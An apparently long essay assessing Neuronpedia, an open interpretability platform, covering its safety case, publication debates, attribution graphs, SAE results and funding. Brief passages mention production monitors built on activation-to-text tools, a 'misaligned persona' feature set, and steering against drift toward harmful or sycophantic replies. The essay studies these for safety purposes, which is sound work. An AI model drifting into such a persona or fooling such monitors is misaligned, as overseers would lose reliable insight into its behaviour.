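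Lin gives no source for the 0.01%, which he uses as an example of a small number, though it isn't obviously small for a website. One invented set of odds that multiplies to 0.01% is a 1 in 20 chance that Neuronpedia leads to an important discovery that would otherwise have come too late, a 1 in 20 chance that developers then use it to align a powerful AI, and a 1 in 25 chance that this is what prevents a catastrophe. If each were 1 in 100 instead, the expected number of lives saved would fall from 800,000 to 8,000. The second step was difficult when Lin wrote. Two months earlier, Sharkey and colleagues had reported that interpretability had so far produced few tools that made the most advanced systems safer in practice.

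Nobody can measure a project's final effect because, as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out, researchers can't run history several times with and without it. They have to use intermediate results instead, and the post advises reducing an estimate according to how many people and steps the outcome depends on. Neuronpedia would have to share the credit for any discovery with the researchers who made it.

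Whether the effort is worthwhile also depends on what else the money could do. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* that its grants for mosquito nets between 2022 and 2024 saved a life for about $5,500 on average. Saving 800,000 lives at that price would cost $4.4 billion, so if the 0.01% figure were right, Neuronpedia would save lives far more cheaply than nets do. A project costing $1 million would match the nets with an improvement of only 0.0000023 percentage points.

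This offers limited reassurance, because an effect that small is impossible to distinguish from no effect, or from harm. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), a discussion of what a 0.01% reduction in existential risk is worth, several participants suggested prices from about $100 million to $1 billion. The person who started the discussion called the figures "very fragile" and, when asked about a 0.00001% reduction, didn't know how anyone could get a robust estimate that low. Lin's reasoning would justify almost any other safety project with a plausible story. It gives a reason to work on AI safety, but a donor choosing between Neuronpedia and another safety project needs evidence about what each achieves.

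### Could openness do harm?

The sum also holds only if the effect is positive. Research that helps people understand AI might also help them build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. In the announcement, Lin and Bloom answered this "dual-use" worry by saying that the benefits of SAEs outweighed the risks, though this might not always be so. They promised to consult other interpretability researchers before being the first to publish a technique or going significantly beyond the state of the art.

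A year earlier, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan had recommended publishing most work widely, but sharing it first with a few trusted people if it might make AI more capable. They found few cases in which interpretability had improved AI so far. They suspected this was because the field wasn't yet very effective, and that better tools would help both safety and capability.

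The researchers they consulted disagreed. Nanda wanted a large, thriving field and was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". Nate Soares, who writes on the dangers of AI, would have preferred a community whose members shared their work freely with each other but not with the rest of the world. Stephen Casper thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it.

Much of the concern came from H3, a language model design that some people saw as a product of interpretability research. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* thought it shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Some researchers want more such results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits the study of how models direct their attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" and calls for methods that lead clearly from analysis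 to better models.

Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into how language models work, which offers Neuronpedia some support. Most of what Lin hosted was also already public. But his promise of consultation offers less protection after the open-source release. His team can ask for advice about what it publishes, but it has no say over what people do with their own copies, and in his post Lin welcomed projects "both safety-related and not".

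Keeping interpretability within a trusted circle would make it harder for outsiders to check what companies say about their models. Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. They cite a 2023 statement in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against regulation by falsely claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Lin wrote in 2025 that interpretability was unsolved, and that anyone who said otherwise was misinformed or "trying to sell you something".

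## How far has Neuronpedia borne out Lin's aims?

Lin wanted Neuronpedia to speed up interpretability research, and he hoped better research would improve the odds of safe AI. Two months after he released the code, the site took on a much more prominent role, hosting the interface for a new method of following how a language model reaches an answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method public on 29 May 2025. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project in collaboration with Decode Research.

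### Tracing a model's answer

The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to its next token. The software uses transcoders to rewrite the model's activity as features, calculates how much each active feature contributed to later ones, drops the weakest contributions, and draws the rest as a network. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the network runs from the words of the prompt to the answer, "Austin".

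To make the calculation manageable, the software treats the model's attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on earlier ones, as fixed for that prompt. The input to any feature t is then a sum over the earlier features s:

input to t = Σ (activation of s × weight from s to t) + remainder

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an input of 10 (the numbers here are invented). A "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5 toward "Texas" contributes 4 × 1.5 = 6 of that input. The remaining 4 includes whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, so a graph never accounts for everything. Anthropic wrote only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

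The user then groups related features and proposes a path, here Dallas → Texas → capital → Austin. Two months after the launch, Neuronpedia let users test such a path by steering. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) reported that suppressing the "capital" features on the Dallas prompt made the model answer "Texas". When he suppressed "Texas", it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento".

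Lin called this "pretty strong evidence" but not proof. The Albany answer is the strongest part of that evidence, because the model still named a state capital when it no longer had the information about which state to use. But this was a well-known example on a small model, and other prompts may give graphs that are much harder to read.

Graphs also need short, accurate labels, and the site's older labelling method often failed to provide them. It showed an AI model the tokens on which a feature was most active, but some features are about the token that comes next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using this method, labelled one such feature "citation numbers". In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) introduced a method that also lists the tokens that follow. For this feature they were all the number 8, and the new label was "say 8". For another feature, the old label described a mixture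 of locations, political words and code, while the new label was "cities". Lin warned that the method might miss patterns that run through longer passages. He gave a handful of examples and no average score, so it isn't clear how often the new labels are better.

### Do researchers use it?

About two weeks after the launch, Lin reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs and that the site had recently handled a record 100,000 API calls (requests for data made by programs) in a day. Neither figure shows how many people used the site, and one person with a script could have made that many calls.

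Published research is better evidence. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Its 18 authors, including Lin, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. Four teams divided the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder. Lin thought a single team would surely have been slower, which is plausible but untested.

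Giuseppe Birardi, who worked outside that group, automated the step in which a user groups features by hand, and used Neuronpedia's own scores to check the simplified graphs. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reported a replacement score of about 0.54 and a completeness score of about 0.83. The first means that just over half of the influence running from the prompt to the answer passed through features he had kept. The second measures how much of the input to the graph's nodes came from sources identified in the graph.

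People have also used SAEBench, the set of tests that Lin helped to build in 2025. SAEBench ran eight kinds of test on more than 200 SAEs and found that an SAE could do better on the usual measures, accuracy and sparsity, without becoming more useful in practice. Lin and Bloom had wanted Neuronpedia to help with this sort of comparison.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, used SAEBench to test a rival to SAEs. Their method looks for directions in which a model's activity departs most from a bell curve, and it doesn't require training a large dictionary. In one test, a simple classifier had to recognise a category of text from only a few directions, and the new method was competitive with public SAEs despite having far fewer directions to choose from. In another, Liu and Han switched off the directions most closely tied to one category and checked whether the classifiers for other categories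 also got worse. Their method worked best when they removed only a few directions, and they didn't consider it a replacement for large SAEs.

The Jacobian lens is the clearest example of how the site can save researchers work. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 as a way to list the concepts active inside a model, including ones that never appear in its answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model Qwen answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens listed "spiders" first. To make a lens for a model, somebody has to estimate its Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Neuronpedia added ten models within days of the launch and offered ready-made lenses for 36.

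Other people then used the lenses. The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a separate website, credits Anthropic for the method and Neuronpedia for the fitted lenses. According to its instructions, about 100 sample prompts are enough for a first lens, while the released lenses used 1,000. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a discussion of the research behind the lens, one participant planned to fit lenses for a team's own models and hoped to add them to Neuronpedia. Someone replied that Neuronpedia had already done this.

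### What have outsiders built?

Lin had opened the code partly because his team couldn't keep up with the work. In June 2025 he thanked three outside programmers for useful but modest additions, such as a setting that avoids downloading the same model twice. He also apologised for a backlog of contributions waiting for review, which meant that volunteers had added to the workload of a team already short of time. Later, the team asked contributors not to paste a task into an AI coding tool and send back whatever came out.

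Around June 2026, ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, listed 98 forks of Neuronpedia and 72 open issues. A fork is a separate copy of the code, and people often make one without developing it further, so the number of forks indicates interest more than work done.

The more original contributions are separate tools that use Neuronpedia's data or formats. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences, built a program that uses a technique from systems biology to look for recurring patterns in attribution graphs. It reads any graph in Neuronpedia's format. Melissa Wessel made a site for comparing two features. Lin and colleagues publicised both in April 2026, along with a toolkit for running interpretability experiments and another for repeating published ones. The toolkits show that the site has an active community, but their developers could have built them without Neuronpedia.

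Kenney's program supports Lin's early argument for common formats, as do the graphs that Goodfire and EleutherAI researchers uploaded from models the site couldn't trace at the time. Neuronpedia checks each upload against a published template based on Anthropic's format, so a tool written for one group's graphs can also read another's.

Institutions have also taken part. On 15 October 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab on the Drift Calibrator, an interface research project.

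Lin also released more of the software behind the site. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes the engine that now runs all of Neuronpedia's production work. It lets researchers read or change a model's activity at 34 standard points, whatever the model's design. In a test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it completed a Jacobian lens run about seven times faster than Transformers, a widely used library, and gave the same outputs. For large models, Lin reported that total throughput increased more than 40 times. His team checked more than 50 models against other engines and found errors in some of those engines. The engine has clearly helped Neuronpedia, which could raise its usage limits and host larger models. Its value to outsiders depends on whether they adopt it, and Lin released it only at the end of August.

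### What happened when SAEs disappointed?

In March 2025, just before Lin's open-source release, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that weren't in the detector's training data. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations trained to separate two categories.

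The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit its own training examples. One using about 20 features could, and it also worked on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap with the ordinary probe. The team made SAE research a lower priority, though they still found SAEs helpful for spotting problems in datasets.

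The test involved finding a concept the researchers could already name and had labelled examples of. An SAE might still help discover a concept nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind didn't abandon the method, and its next collection, Gemma Scope 2, covered the Gemma 3 models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the collection has more than 64 million features across ten models, more than Neuronpedia's entire collection when Lin released the code.

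Neuronpedia kept adding SAEs, including 14 in the spring of 2026, but it also moved into other methods:

| Date | Addition | Developed by | What a user can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Attribution graphs | Anthropic | How features contribute to an answer |
| January 2026 | Assistant Axis | Anthropic fellows | A direction linked to the model's assistant character |
| April 2026 | Graphs with attention | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | Why one token draws on another |
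| April 2026 | Weight-sparse model | OpenAI | A Python-code model with few connections |
| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders | Anthropic | Activations translated into English |
| June 2026 | HeadVis | Anthropic | Over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens | Anthropic | Concepts active inside the model |

Natural language autoencoders depart furthest from the original dashboards. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explained that each one is a pair of models. The verbalizer turns activations into English, and the reconstructor turns the English back into activations, which are scored on how closely they match the originals. As with an SAE, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. Lin and Chanin warned that the text can be confabulated and asked for someone to write reliable tests "that aren't easily gameable".

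Lin and Chanin also tried giving the verbalizer SAE features in place of ordinary activations. It sometimes produced reasonable labels, and they said they had "no idea why this (sometimes) works". Using the new models to score existing labels was harder. When the reconstructor turned a label into activations, the result almost never pointed in the same direction as the feature. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's text worked better, especially when they used only the text's last paragraph, which happened to describe the token itself. They called that trick "extremely hacky", and it depended on how these particular models arranged their answers.

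Publishing such rough work quickly led to an extension. Francesco Zaffino, who had already been experimenting with the method, used one model's verbalizer to explain another model's features by first mapping the activations from one model to the other. Lin and Chanin (2026) reported his extension less than a month later in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. They also described natural language autoencoders that Caleb DeLeeuw had trained for a small Gemma model on a consumer graphics card with 4 GB of memory.

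On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia returned to neurons. It announced on its blog that it had added 8.6 million of them from nine models, with 1.3 million "community explanations". Research had given neurons a better reputation by then. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that researchers could trace a model's behaviour through about as few neurons as SAE features, without having to train an SAE. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On a task like the Dallas prompt, small groups of neurons mapped a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. But a short list of neurons can contain polysemantic ones, so Nanda's objection to the game still applies.

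The word "community" doesn't specify whether people or AI models wrote the explanations. People probably didn't write most of them by hand, since 1.3 million would have taken more than 65 years at the pace of the players in Lin's game. Neuronpedia also credits some explanations of SAE features to both an AI model and the user who requested them, so a user can contribute an explanation by clicking a button. Even with no duplicates, 1.3 million explanations would cover only about 15% of the neurons.

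In 2023, Lin worried that Neuronpedia might get stuck with the wrong unit. It has adapted repeatedly, though partly by hosting nearly everything, so Lin hasn't had to decide which unit is right.

### Can it last?

Lin paid for the first servers himself. An early grant through Manifund brought in $2,500, enough to score about 10,400 explanations in the game. The supporters Neuronpedia now lists include Anthropic, the large grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing catastrophic risks. The list has no amounts or end dates, so it gives little idea of how secure the project is.

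Neuronpedia's costs have grown. By June 2026, the site was running more than 20 models for live use. The team doesn't charge researchers for higher usage limits, and the company Modal donated the computing power for two of the new SAEs.

Anthropic is both a funder of Neuronpedia and its main source of new methods. Five of the nine releases featured on Neuronpedia's home page come from Anthropic or its fellows. If Anthropic stopped sharing its methods, the site would have much less to launch. Neuronpedia might also be less critical of a funder's methods, though Lin and his colleagues have been open about the flaws in Anthropic's. They warned about confabulation in natural language autoencoders and wrote that the Assistant Axis was "not unbreakable of course". SAEBench gave researchers a way to compare SAEs from many sources, but in May 2026 Lin and Chanin were still looking for someone to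 do the same for natural language autoencoders.

The project also depends on Lin, its primary contributor and the only person to sign the announcement of interp-engine. But more people now share the specialised work. David Chanin develops SAELens, Decode's library for training SAEs, and Michael Hanna maintains the circuit-tracing library. In January 2026, the team thanked them and others as the people "who do the real work behind the scenes".

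Even so, Neuronpedia shows signs of strain. Its *Gemma Scope 2* gave 26 January 2026 as the expected date for finishing the uploads and labels, but on 28 January the team moved it to 14 February. If Lin left, anyone could still copy the code and more than five terabytes of data, so the dashboards would probably survive. The live tools would need somebody to pay for the hardware and keep up with new models.

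### Does it make AI safer?

Some of the site's material is aimed directly at safety. The Gemma Scope 2 demo focuses on safety-relevant features in the largest Gemma 3 model, and another release reproduces research on features linked to a "misaligned persona". These help people study dangerous behaviour, which is still far from preventing it.

The Assistant Axis comes closer, because it changes what a model does. Researchers found a direction in the model's activity that tracks how closely it is behaving like its usual assistant character. The demo compares an ordinary copy of Llama 70B with one whose activity along that direction is kept within set limits. Users can watch the limited copy resist a drift toward harmful or sycophantic replies, or try to make it fail in their own conversations. The demo's few chosen examples show that the technique can work, but not how often it does. An AI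 company would also have to adopt the technique for it to protect anyone.

The strongest link to a deployed system is through Anthropic. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Completely explaining a network had proved difficult, so his team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. They were having more success turning internal activity into text, and Anthropic was already basing some of its production monitors on tools that did this. The team didn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

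Natural language autoencoders belong to this family of tools, and Neuronpedia lets outsiders test them on open models. But Anthropic developed the method and could have built its monitors without Neuronpedia. Lin's site would deserve some of the credit if, for example, its users discovered when the translations are false and Anthropic then improved its monitors. The free limit of 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens each, is enough for small experiments of that kind.

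Lindsey's announcement is less encouraging for the oldest part of Lin's plan, an encyclopedia with an entry for every neuron. Such an encyclopedia is most useful to people trying to explain a whole network. Less than a month after Neuronpedia announced its 8.6 million neurons, its most important partner had made that goal a lower priority.
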